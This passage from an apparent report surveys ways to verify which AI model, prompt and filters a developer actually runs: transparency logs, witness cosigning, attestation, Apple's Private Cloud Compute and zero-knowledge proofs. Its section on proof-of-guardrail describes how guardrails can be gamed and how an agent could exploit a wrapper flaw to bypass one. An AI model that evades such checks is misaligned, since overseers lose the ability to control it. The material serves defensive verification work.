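Laurie and colleagues designed their log for Certificate Transparency, which protects visitors to websites. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to vouch for sites. If an authority makes a mistake or loses control of its keys, an attacker can get a valid certificate for somebody else's site. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces Certificate Transparency to an attack of this kind, the 2011 hack of the authority DigiNotar.

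Under Certificate Transparency, a certificate authority submits each new certificate to a public log and gets back a signed timestamp, which the website shows to the visitor's browser. The designers expected browsers to refuse certificates without one, which gives authorities a strong reason to log everything they issue. The owner of a site watches the logs for certificates in the site's name. The log doesn't prevent a bad certificate, but the owner can find it, get the authority to revoke it and, in a serious case, ask browser makers to stop trusting that authority.

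An AI developer could adopt the same mathematics quite easily, but two things that make it useful for websites would be missing. First, a site's owner can easily tell whether she requested a certificate. A user who sees only a new commitment knows that an assistant's prompt changed, but can't tell whether the change was a spelling correction or a political instruction. Second, a browser is independent software on the visitor's own computer, so it can reject a certificate, while the ChatGPT app comes from OpenAI, the company the user would be checking. A business that uses a model through an API could write software that refuses any answer without a logged manifest, but most people could not.

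Developers could make the entries more informative by adding a sentence that describes the change and a date when they will open the commitment, perhaps three months later for a prompt. They could also log documents that are already public in full. A log of system cards and model specs would have preserved the passage that Anthropic replaced in Fable 5's system card, with almost no effort and without exposing anything confidential.

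A public log protects people only if someone reads the entries, and nobody is obliged to. Willison's comparisons of published prompts show how much one attentive person can find. But a reader who looks only for changes can miss what was there from the start. If Anthropic had logged a manifest for Fable 5 on launch day, the hidden limit would have been part of the first entry, and no later entry would have drawn attention to it until Anthropic reversed the policy.

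### Two versions of the same log

All the proofs above compare a log with itself, so a dishonest operator can defeat them by keeping two logs. Suppose a developer wants to serve one ministry a slanted prompt. It copies its public log, adds the manifest for the slanted prompt to the copy, and shows the copy only to the ministry. The ministry's software requests an inclusion proof and gets a valid one. The next day it requests a consistency proof, which is also valid because the developer has only added entries to the copy. Everyone else sees the original log, which passes the same checks.

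This is a *split view*. Laurie and colleagues admit that it defeats their auditing methods, and they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms solve the problem. When Google announced a tool for signing AI models in April 2025, it claimed that a public log makes split-view attacks impossible. A log can't do this by itself, but the claim is true if the operator is honest or if people who see different copies compare them.

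A split view is hard to maintain, however. Once the two logs differ, no consistency proof can connect them, so the developer has to keep showing the ministry the false copy indefinitely. If a ministry official ever compares a tree head with one that a journalist has saved for the same number of entries, the two signed statements will contradict each other. Anyone can check the signatures, and the developer has no innocent explanation for signing both.

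Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed making this comparison compulsory. The operator sends each new tree head to a group of *witnesses*, independent servers run by different organisations. Each witness checks that the new log extends the one it last approved, and then signs the tree head. The user's software accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

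A group of witnesses can tolerate corrupt members as long as they make up less than a third of it. Suppose a tree head needs signatures from seven of ten witnesses, and three of the ten secretly work for the operator. To get two conflicting tree heads approved, the operator needs 14 signatures. The seven honest witnesses each sign only one version, which gives seven signatures. The three corrupt ones sign both, which brings the total to 13, one short. The corrupt witnesses also can't block the log by refusing to sign, because the seven honest ones are enough. Syta and colleagues give the example of more than 3,000 witnesses, any 1,000 of whom could conspire without success.

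Groups of this size are technically feasible. In tests with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. The system combines their signatures into one of about 100 bytes, little larger than an ordinary signature. Adding it to an existing Certificate Transparency server took a 315-line code change. Recruiting witnesses would probably be harder than running them, but an AI developer's log might need only a dozen or so if they included, for example, universities, newspapers and rival companies in several countries.

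The user's software can check the combined signature without contacting anyone, so the check works even if an attacker controls the user's internet connection and blocks access to honest copies of the log. Under ordinary Certificate Transparency, a user in that position might never detect the attack.

Witnesses do not need to understand what they sign. Syta and colleagues expect witnesses to miss many malicious statements at first, but every statement becomes visible to people who might understand it. Witnesses can also enforce simple rules, such as allowing only one official file for each version number of a program. For an AI system, they could allow only one current manifest for each product and group of users, which would stop a developer from sealing a neutral prompt and a slanted one on the same day and choosing between them later.

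### Secret orders

An honest log operator may still receive an order to deceive someone. Syta and colleagues warn that governments or well-funded criminals might force or bribe a software company to send a compromised update to particular users. The update would carry the company's genuine signature, so those users' devices would install it.

This fear became prominent after the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Bryan Ford, one of the inventors of witness cosigning, later released a tool for it. According to CyberScoop, an iPhone with this protection would reject any update that lacked enough witness signatures, even one that Apple had made for a single person under a secret court order. Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell University, also raised with CyberScoop the broader question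 of how people know what software they are running.

Witnesses can only make a targeted update visible. They can't overrule a court that orders one, and people who favour such orders would regard that as proper. A court might also order the witnesses to keep quiet, but it would struggle to silence witnesses in a dozen countries.

*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2017) presents a complete update system built on this idea. Witnesses check that each release follows the project's rules, and some of them rebuild the program from its source code to confirm that the finished file comes from it. The release enters the log only after it passes these checks. In tests on packages for Debian, a version of Linux, the process took an average of five minutes per release. Users got security comparable to checking every update themselves, using a fifth of the bandwidth. *Software Distribution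 Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a similar log for APT, the tool that installs software on many Linux computers. The log can detect backdoors aimed at particular users without creating extra work for the volunteers who maintain the packages.

Both systems depend on rebuilding the program from its source, which works poorly for weights. To rebuild a large model, a witness would have to repeat its training with the developer's data and as much computing power as the developer used. Even then, small numerical differences between machines would probably produce different weights. Witnesses could rebuild the software around the model but would have to accept the weights as supplied.

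A user's device also can't refuse an update to a hosted assistant, because the developer makes the update on its own servers. An iPhone can check an update before installing it because the update has to reach the phone. If a government ordered a developer to change an assistant's answers for one person, the developer could make the change on its servers, and the person's device would receive only the answers. Apple has tried to address this problem for Private Cloud Compute, its own AI servers, by linking a public log to evidence from the servers' hardware.

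### Signed models

AI developers have so far used these tools mainly for *open models*, whose weights anyone can download. In April 2025 Google, the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a model signing library, through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It uses Sigstore, an existing system for signing software. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who describe the design, explain how a publisher signs a model:

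1. The library hashes every file in the model's folder in a fixed order. It can split large files into pieces and hash these separately, which is faster.
2. The publisher logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes.
3. The publisher's computer signs the hash with a key that it creates for this purpose and never needs again.
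4. The signature goes into Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns an inclusion proof.

People who download the model can hash their copy and check it against the signature and the proof. The publisher can watch the log for signatures it did not make. Impersonation is a realistic danger. Researchers have found 1,681 leaked access keys for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and some could have let a stranger upload a malicious model under somebody else's name.

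Hashing takes little time, even for very large models. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (30 gigabytes) in about one second. The 405-billion-parameter version, with all its accompanying files, was 2,276 gigabytes and took about 32 minutes, largely because it was far too big for the server's memory. Signing added about half a second. Hashing a one-terabyte file took 13 minutes, compared with 69 minutes to save it. This would be a minor delay for a developer that replaces its weights every few weeks, and hashing a system prompt takes a tiny fraction of a second.

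However, experience with signatures suggests that a voluntary log of AI updates would attract few entries unless large customers or regulators insisted on it. Hugging Face has long offered an older kind of signature, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of its models used it. The main repository for Python software dropped a similar option because few people used it and many signatures were impossible to verify. The main repository for Java, by contrast, requires signatures.

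Model signing also deals with a different adversary, protecting a publisher and its users from someone who tampers with the files between them. The secret updates described earlier came from the developers themselves, and a developer can sign an altered model as easily as the original. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that a signature doesn't show what a model does or how its publisher made it.

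### Identity hashes, recorded tests and escrow

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and its founding minister of digital affairs, proposed extending these methods to the models that companies keep on their own servers. The proposal starts from a comparison with commercial operating systems, whose makers can list the hash of every component even though the code is proprietary. AI developers publish nothing of the kind. The plan has three steps:

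1. Each version that a developer deploys gets an identity hash, which becomes part of the model's ID. The developer runs the model in such a way that the same input always gives the same output, so that others can replay an answer.
2. The developer runs the safety tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that can report which software it has loaded. The permanent record includes complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
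3. The developer places a copy of the deployed system in escrow, with a schedule for releasing it that the developer has fixed in advance. Anyone can then check the old hashes and transcripts against the real thing. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The first step would change what a model ID means. Anthropic's IDs currently identify only the weights. If the hash covered the whole manifest, customers would see a new ID after every edit to a prompt or filter, which would be hard to work with for a business that wanted a stable model. A hash of only the weights would add little to the present system. Two identifiers, one for the weights and one for the manifest, would probably serve customers better.

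With escrow, someone else would hold a copy of the data in case the developer refused to open its commitments or claimed to have lost the data. That copy would also be a target for thieves, and a leading model's would be very valuable. The release date would also be hard to set. One option in the proposal is to wait until publicly available models are at least as capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks. Release would then be fairly safe, but people could argue for years over whether the condition had been met. Escrow would therefore do little for a hospital that needed to know this week whether its assistant had changed. Its main value would be as a deterrent, because a developer that lied about its system would know that someone else already held the evidence.

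The second step is the closest to current practice. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 report on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside such an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute ran the evaluation without seeing the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions. Such a record can establish which system took the test, but not which system answers ordinary users.

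## Hardware proof of what is running

*Remote attestation* can give ordinary users evidence of which system is answering them. A chip in the server measures the software that starts on the server and signs the result. The user's device checks the signed result before sending a question.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area like the one that hosted the test of Google's Gemini model. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, Amazon has its own version, Nitro Enclaves, and NVIDIA has added similar protection to its AI chips. Cloud companies sell the technology as *confidential computing*, mainly to customers who don't want the cloud company to read their data. People worried about secret updates need its other function, showing that a server runs the software its operator claims.

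### From start-up to the first question

Suppose a phone is about to send a question to an AI server. Attestation then takes six steps:

1. The server measures its own start-up, a process called *measured boot*. The manufacturer fixes the first program in the chip. That program hashes the next one before starting it, which hashes the one after, and so on up to the software that runs the model.
2. The chip accumulates these hashes in a register that no software can set directly. Software can only extend it, by the rule R_new = H(R_old, h), where h is the hash of the component about to load. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a change to any component changes the final value, and software that loads later can't restore it.
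3. The phone sends a fresh random number as a challenge. This stops the developer from replaying a signed result that it saved last month, before it altered the software.
4. The chip signs the register, the random number and a public key that the server created after starting. The signing key never leaves the hardware, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for it with a certificate.
5. The phone checks the signature and compares the register with a published value, such as an entry in a transparency log.
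6. The phone encrypts its question with the server's public key, so that only this machine can read it.

Without the last step, a dishonest developer could keep one unaltered server to answer the challenges and send all the questions to a different one.

The register covers only the software that the server measured as it loaded. It doesn't cover files that the software reads afterwards, which usually include the model's weights. Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in TEEs, explains in its *Attestation architecture* documentation that the processor doesn't measure the weights because they load from disk after start-up. Tinfoil therefore puts their hash in a configuration file, along with the hashes of the firmware and the system image, and publishes the file on GitHub. Measured software can then reject any weights with a different hash. An operator could do the same for a system prompt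 or a filter setting, but if it doesn't, the attestation stays valid even when the prompt changes.

### Reproducible builds

A matching hash shows that the server runs a particular binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler produces from a program's source code. A developer could publish harmless source code, run a binary compiled from different code, and still pass every step above, because the phone compares only the hashes of binaries. Experts can work out what a binary does, but slowly and with a good chance of missing something.

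A *reproducible build* is set up so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then compile the published source, hash the result and compare it with the attested value. Ordinary builds often fail this test. For instance, a compiler may insert the date or a folder name into the file, which changes the hash.

Only a few people need to rebuild the software, since each of them would see a mismatch. Tinfoil uses an automated GitHub process to create each release and records the measurements in a public log, so customers who don't want to rebuild anything can rely on GitHub instead. Chip makers have also published the source code for some of the underlying software. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists AMD's TEE firmware, Intel's TDX modules and Arm's Trusted Firmware among the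 critical components whose code is now public.

None of this helps with weights, which have no readable source that would tell anyone what the model will do.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs the best-known working system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It introduced PCC in 2024 to handle requests that its phones and computers can't, such as summarising an email. Apple built PCC so that even its own staff could not read people's requests, but the same mechanisms also make it hard to change the server software in secret.

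Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with the same security chip as an iPhone. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add to the approved list while the server is running. Apple left out the remote login and debugging tools that data centre engineers normally use. It publishes the measurements of all the code in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. The device can't block an update on Apple's servers, but a server with unlogged software would receive nothing that it could read.

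Apple also promised to publish the software image of every release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. Outsiders can learn immediately that Apple has logged a new release, but they may wait up to 90 days to examine it, and devices can use it in the meantime.

Apple gives researchers more help than any of the chatbot companies discussed so far. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine. Apple has published the source code of selected components, including the code that creates and checks attestations. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a PCC server, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks. Apple has also had the accountants Ernst & Young examine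 its claims about the controls it used when preparing PCC servers for use, covering the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

The design also makes it harder to single people out. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and the software that assigns servers doesn't receive the user's identity. If Apple logged a special release meant for one ministry, it would have trouble directing that ministry's requests to the servers running it. But the server can read the request, which may reveal who wrote it.

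#### An outside examination

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the PCC protocol. But they also note that Apple's builds are not reproducible and that the published binaries lack labels that would make them easier to follow. Outsiders can check that a server runs a logged binary, but can't confirm that the binary came from the published source.

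This gap had practical consequences. Apple gives each device anonymous tokens, which prove that the device may use PCC but don't reveal its owner. Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signature on one of these tokens with zeros, and the server still accepted it. Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature, so they concluded that Apple had apparently not activated the check. The server also accepted a combination of tokens from two different Macs, although Apple wrote in its documentation that PCC verifies that the tokens belong together.

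Every request still needed a valid one-time token, so these faults did not let strangers into the system. They matter more as evidence that source code can be a poor guide to what a server does. A reproducible build would have shown whether Apple compiled the code it published. Even that might not have explained the missing check, because a setting can switch off a check that is in the code.

#### Weights and prompts

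In its announcement, Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code running on PCC", but it is much less clear whether the log also covers the model. Apple says only that "model assets" have the same integrity protection as code, the kind that seals the system files on a Mac. That protects the weights from an intruder who tampers with them on a server. It doesn't stop Apple from sealing different weights, and Apple doesn't promise in the announcement to publish a hash of the weights.

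Other evidence suggests that parts of the system can change separately from the main software. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, reproduces the topic list of Apple's PCC security guide. The list includes settings that Apple can update while a server is running, and "cloud-distributed assets" that help manage a server's behaviour. Apple may well log some of these, but we can't tell from the topic list alone. The research tools also come with demonstration models, which would not show outsiders how the production model behaves.

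Dittmar and colleagues ran thousands of benchmark questions through PCC between December 2025 and early March 2026. They needed to know whether the model had stayed the same throughout, especially since news of a new model had come out in January. The log did not give them a plain identifier for the weights that they could look up, so they repeated selected questions and found that the answers had not changed.

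Parts of the prompt are easier to inspect because the user's device assembles the request, including the prompt, the choice of model and the settings. Dittmar and colleagues changed the system prompt from a modified Mac. Anyone with the skill to examine the device can read the instructions that start there, but Apple could still add others on the server, inside the logged code or in a separate file. Overall, users have good evidence about PCC's code, some about its prompts and little about its weights.

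#### Apple's control over updates

Apple decides what software PCC runs, and no outsider has to approve a release. Devices accept only software that Apple has approved. If Apple logged a release that slanted its summaries of political news, every iPhone would accept it. Users who objected would have to stop using the affected features, because Dittmar and colleagues found no setting that restricts Apple's AI to models on the device.

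The log is valuable because such a release would leave permanent evidence. An article on confidential computing in ACM Queue argues that this is a strong deterrent that still lets companies update their services as quickly as they need to. The argument is convincing for a change that an expert could find in the code, but weaker for a change in a file of weights, which Apple may not log and nobody could read anyway.

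### Binding an audit to a model

Two experiments have applied attestation more directly to promises about AI behaviour. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues wanted users to be able to check that the model answering them was the one that had passed an audit. In their scenario, the developer won't share the model's weights, and the auditor won't share its test questions because the developer could train the model on them.

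The protocol has an optional first stage, in which a trusted execution environment (TEE) compresses a large model to a size it can run and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. For the audit, the developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

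Later, a TEE that serves the public checks that its model's hash matches the audited one, and stops if it doesn't. A user sends it an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with another signed statement covering the model, prompt, answer and audit score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show a regulator which audited model produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models.

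| | Enclave | No enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| General knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Rate of toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave hardly changed the results, and most of the loss of accuracy came from compressing the model and giving it less room for text. But the enclave was far too slow for a commercial chatbot. It also cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues give. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

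Most of that gap comes from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. At the time, that protection did not work across several GPUs, so it could not be used for the largest models.

A developer that adopted this scheme could not secretly change the weights behind an audited service. Each answer would carry the hash of the model that produced it, and the developer would need a new audit before claiming a score for a new model. The user's prompt also goes directly into the TEE, so nobody could add hidden instructions on the way. A commercial assistant's own system prompt, filters and tools would have to become part of the measured software, so every edit to them would produce a new measurement.

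Schnabl and colleagues compare their prototype's openness with Apple's and write that anyone can rebuild and inspect the environment. This may be true of their prototype, but it doesn't match what Dittmar and colleagues found about Apple's PCC.

### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has the smaller aim of letting a developer prove, without revealing how an AI agent works, that its guardrail ran. A *guardrail* is a filter that checks what the agent receives, does or says. Without such proof, a developer can easily claim to use a well-known guardrail and then leave it out to save money.

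In one design, an open-source guardrail runs inside a wrapper program, and everything that goes into or out of the agent passes through the wrapper. A trusted execution environment (TEE) measures the wrapper when it starts, and the developer loads the private agent afterwards. For each answer, the TEE signs a statement that includes the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can check the statement offline against the wrapper's public code.

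The researchers ran their tests on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The user's check caught every change. Hashes and signatures that work properly should catch such changes, so the trials tested the engineering more than the idea.

The delays and expense were bearable for a chatbot. Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the answers 25% to 38% slower. Creating the signed statement added 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because Nitro Enclaves have to keep everything in memory.

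Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their test, Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A malicious developer can also study a public guardrail and practise until harmful answers get past it. For example, a financial news agent could mislead its users while showing them a valid proof. The agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands that bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts, which can't execute anything on their own.

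That suggestion would make the wrapper safer, but the developer could still change the prompts without affecting the attestation, because the TEE doesn't measure the agent. The models, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard, also ran outside the TEE, on other companies' servers, and Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust those companies. Their method can prove that one component ran, which is useful when that component is in dispute.

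### What API customers can check today

Customers of the leading developers can't yet use any of this to check a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use, drawing on documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had online in May 2026. Fifteen had some commercial version, including usage records, output filters and rate limits. Attestation of the model was not among them, because none of the four offered it through the interface that customers use to send requests.

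Google and Amazon rent out TEEs, but customers have to run their own software in them. Ansari found no documentation of confidential hosting from Anthropic or OpenAI. Jin and colleagues cite a June 2025 Anthropic research report on the subject, but the report doesn't show that customers can buy such a service. Ansari expects that companies could offer attestation within two to three years if a regulator required it, and attributes the delay to their product decisions, since the technology exists. PCC supports this view, although Apple doesn't let other companies build on it.

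Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' reasoning so that, when a customer sends it back in a later request, the company can confirm that its own model wrote it. The signature doesn't show the customer which weights or system prompt were used. A certificate for each answer that covered the weights, the input and the hardware would be far more useful, but Ansari estimates that this is five to ten years away.

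Ansari also rated which opponents each method could withstand, classifying opponents by three levels of resources and by role: developer, *deployer* (whoever runs the model for others), user or someone who retrains the model. The ratings for developers are mostly blank because Ansari treats training a model and serving it as separate jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic do both, so the deployer ratings are the relevant ones for ChatGPT and Claude.

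Those ratings get worse as the deployer's resources grow. Attestation is one of only two methods rated adequate against a deployer with moderate resources. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, 17 of the 20 methods are rated inadequate, and only attestation, signatures on a model's use of tools, and rate limits offer even partial protection.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods for readiness and agreed exactly on five, but didn't rate how well they work against opponents. The score for attestation also assumes that companies have already turned it into a product. Oddly, the researcher rated attestation adequate against a moderately capable deployer but not against a weak one. The broad conclusion is still plausible, because an organisation that owns the machines can interfere with them in ways that nobody else can.

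### Who has the machine

A TEE isolates software from the rest of the computer, including programs that the computer's owner controls. This works well against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, but here the developer may own the computer and have physical access to it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a similar service on commercially available TEEs, describes the danger of a provider that can bypass every security mechanism because it controls both the hardware and the software. TEEs are meant to limit that power, but they protect less well against someone who can physically open the machine than against software.

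The signature is the phone's only evidence of what software a server is running. Anyone who obtained a chip's signing key could therefore sign a false statement that the server was running the published software, and every check on the user's side would succeed.

In 2025, several teams of researchers with physical access to servers broke the attestation of major processors from Intel and AMD. Both companies replied that they had not promised protection against physical attacks of this kind. That exclusion may be acceptable to a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company and trusts it to guard them. But it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to check on the company that runs the data centre, because that company has physical access to the servers.

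Attestation can recover from some flaws. The signed measurements include the firmware, so users can reject machines whose software has a known fault, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. But this helps only after someone has disclosed the fault, and only if an update can fix it.

#### Apple's answer to physical attacks

Apple plans for attackers with physical access to PCC servers. Before it seals a server, it takes high-resolution images of the components and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. The server gets the certificate that devices require only after these checks. Each device encrypts its request so that only a few servers can read it, so an attacker who broke into one server would see a small, random share of the traffic.

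These precautions are sensible against thieves and infiltrators, but they do much less against Apple itself. On its own servers, Apple makes the chip, certifies its key, writes the software, runs the log, and writes the program on the phone that checks all of this. A dishonest Apple could in principle certify a key that had never been inside a sealed chip. The outside observer or an employee might notice, but the cryptography would not reveal it.

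In June 2026, Apple moved some of its AI features to machines it doesn't own. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that PCC now also runs in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors, for its most demanding requests. Google keeps the machines, but Apple approves the software, and users' devices reject any software that Apple hasn't approved. In addition to relying on the TEEs, Apple publishes and attests the software around them, down to the firmware.

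In this extension, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to secretly add a doctored server. For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation also depends on at least two *roots of trust* from independent companies. A root of trust is the hardware key on which all the other checks depend. Stealing one company's key or getting its cooperation is therefore not enough to forge an attestation.

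This is an improvement for someone who distrusts Apple, since Apple no longer makes all the hardware used to verify its software. But Google houses the machines, supplies one of the security chips and contributed the Gemini technology behind Apple's new models, so the check by a second company matters a great deal. Apple said at the launch that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the early versions offered less protection than the finished design.

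The table sets out whom a user has to trust in each of these systems.

| | Apple, own servers | Apple, Google's servers | Schnabl and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the security hardware? | Apple | Google, Intel, NVIDIA | Amazon | Amazon |
| Who keeps the machine? | Apple | Google | Amazon | Amazon |
| Whose software checks the attestation? | Apple's | Apple's | The user's choice | The user's choice |
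| Does the attestation cover the weights? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |

#### Separating the roles

A developer that rents its servers is easier to check than one that owns them. In both experiments, Amazon made the hardware and kept the machines, so a developer that wanted to forge an attestation would have needed Amazon's help or a way into its buildings. When Google serves its Gemini models from its own data centres, the developer and the owner of the machines are the same company.

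Someone also has to verify the signatures, and the host often offers to do it. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that a customer can send the signed measurements from certain rented machines to a Google service, which checks them and returns the details for the customer to compare with its own policy. This would do little for a customer who suspects Google. According to Intel's *What's New*, Intel's own verification service has been able to check some of Google's machines since April 2025, in a limited preview. This separates the verifier from the host, though Intel also makes the chips in those machines.

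Attestation can also give false alarms. Google warns of a known problem in which a GPU's attestation can fail with a mismatched measurement even without tampering. As part of the workaround, the customer has to shut the machine down completely. A phone that blocked the connection after every mismatch would sometimes lock people out needlessly, and a company that saw many false alarms might start to ignore them all, including a real one.

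Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each user can rely on the manufacturer she trusts most. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also increases the developer's risk, because every additional TEE holds a copy of the weights and a flaw in any one TEE could expose the model to theft.

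## Mathematical proof and recomputation of outputs

Users who rely on attestation still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the server. A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* doesn't require trust in either. *Inference* means running a trained model to produce an answer. The developer sends a mathematical proof with each answer, and the user's computer uses the proof to check that the committed model produced the answer. This is far slower than attestation, and until recently nobody could do it for a large model in a reasonable time.

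A cheaper method needs no advanced mathematics. Someone the users trust gets a copy of the weights, reruns a random sample of past prompts and compares the new answers with the originals.

### What a proof states

The developer first publishes a commitment c to the model's weights W. When a user sends a question x and receives an answer y, the proof establishes this statement:

*The developer knows weights W and a salt r such that H(W, r) = c and M(x, W) = y.*

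M is the model's architecture, the fixed procedure for combining the weights with the input. The user knows c, x, y and M, but not W or r. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as C(x, w) = y, where C is the whole computation and w, the *witness*, is everything the prover keeps secret.

A useful proof system has three properties, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, define for AI audits:

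- *Completeness*: if the developer really ran the committed model, it can produce a proof that passes the check.
- *Soundness*: if it ran anything else, it can't produce such a proof without an impossible amount of computing or absurd luck.
- *Zero knowledge*: the proof tells the user nothing about the weights that the question and answer don't already reveal.

The proof's soundness protects the user, and its zero-knowledge property protects the developer's trade secrets. The model's architecture is usually disclosed, since the user needs it to know what the proof is about.

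The proof is an ordinary file, so a journalist or a court can check it years later without the developer's help. Some proof systems require trust in a one-time setup, in which several people jointly generate public numbers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could use a setup with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one was honest. They also describe an alternative that needs no setup.

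### Why neural networks are costly to prove

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to do. The ordinary way of multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, takes n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product P, a checker can pick a random list v of n numbers and test whether A(Bv) equals Pv, which takes only 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. A wrong P almost never passes if the random numbers come from a large enough range.

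Users can't run this test directly because they don't have the weights, but proof systems use related shortcuts on committed data. According to a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance*, special methods for matrix multiplication are much faster than general-purpose proofs. The developer still has to do all the multiplications, and proving them takes extra work.

The other operations are more awkward because proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime and can only add and multiply. To prove that 17 divided by 3 is 5 with remainder 2, for example, the developer supplies the 5 and the 2, and the proof shows that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that 2 is smaller than 3.

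Fractions need *fixed-point arithmetic*, in which the developer multiplies every number by a scale factor and rounds it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues show how this can go wrong in *softmax*, the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Suppose two options have the values 0.5 and 1, so their probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the values become 500 and 1,000, which sum to 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1, so the second option gets a probability of 1 instead of 2/3. Multiplying by 1,000 again before dividing gives 333 and 667, which are correct at that scale, but the calculation then involves larger numbers.

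Softmax also uses exponentials, which are hard to express as additions and multiplications. The *non-linear functions* between a network's layers, such as the function that replaces every negative number with zero, are hard to express this way too. The usual solution is for the developer to prove that each input-output pair appears in a lookup table of correct pairs.

Greater precision requires bigger tables and more proving time. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved one training step of an image model on a single image, the proof took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 2¹² and 328.3 seconds with 2¹⁵. Checking it took about 0.01 seconds in both cases. Simpler rounding can also reduce a model's accuracy. One small image model was 59.1% accurate when division always rounded down and 70.4% accurate when it rounded to the nearest number.

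The converted model therefore differs slightly from the original. The developer has to answer users with the converted version, because otherwise the proof would apply to a different model from the one users received answers from.

### What proofs have cost so far

ZKAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, handled image classifiers and a simple film recommender, which are tiny compared with a chatbot. One of its audits addresses a problem similar to secret updates. It tests whether a recommender has ranked an item lower than its own scores imply, as a social network might do to bury a post. At cloud prices, the audit cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point.

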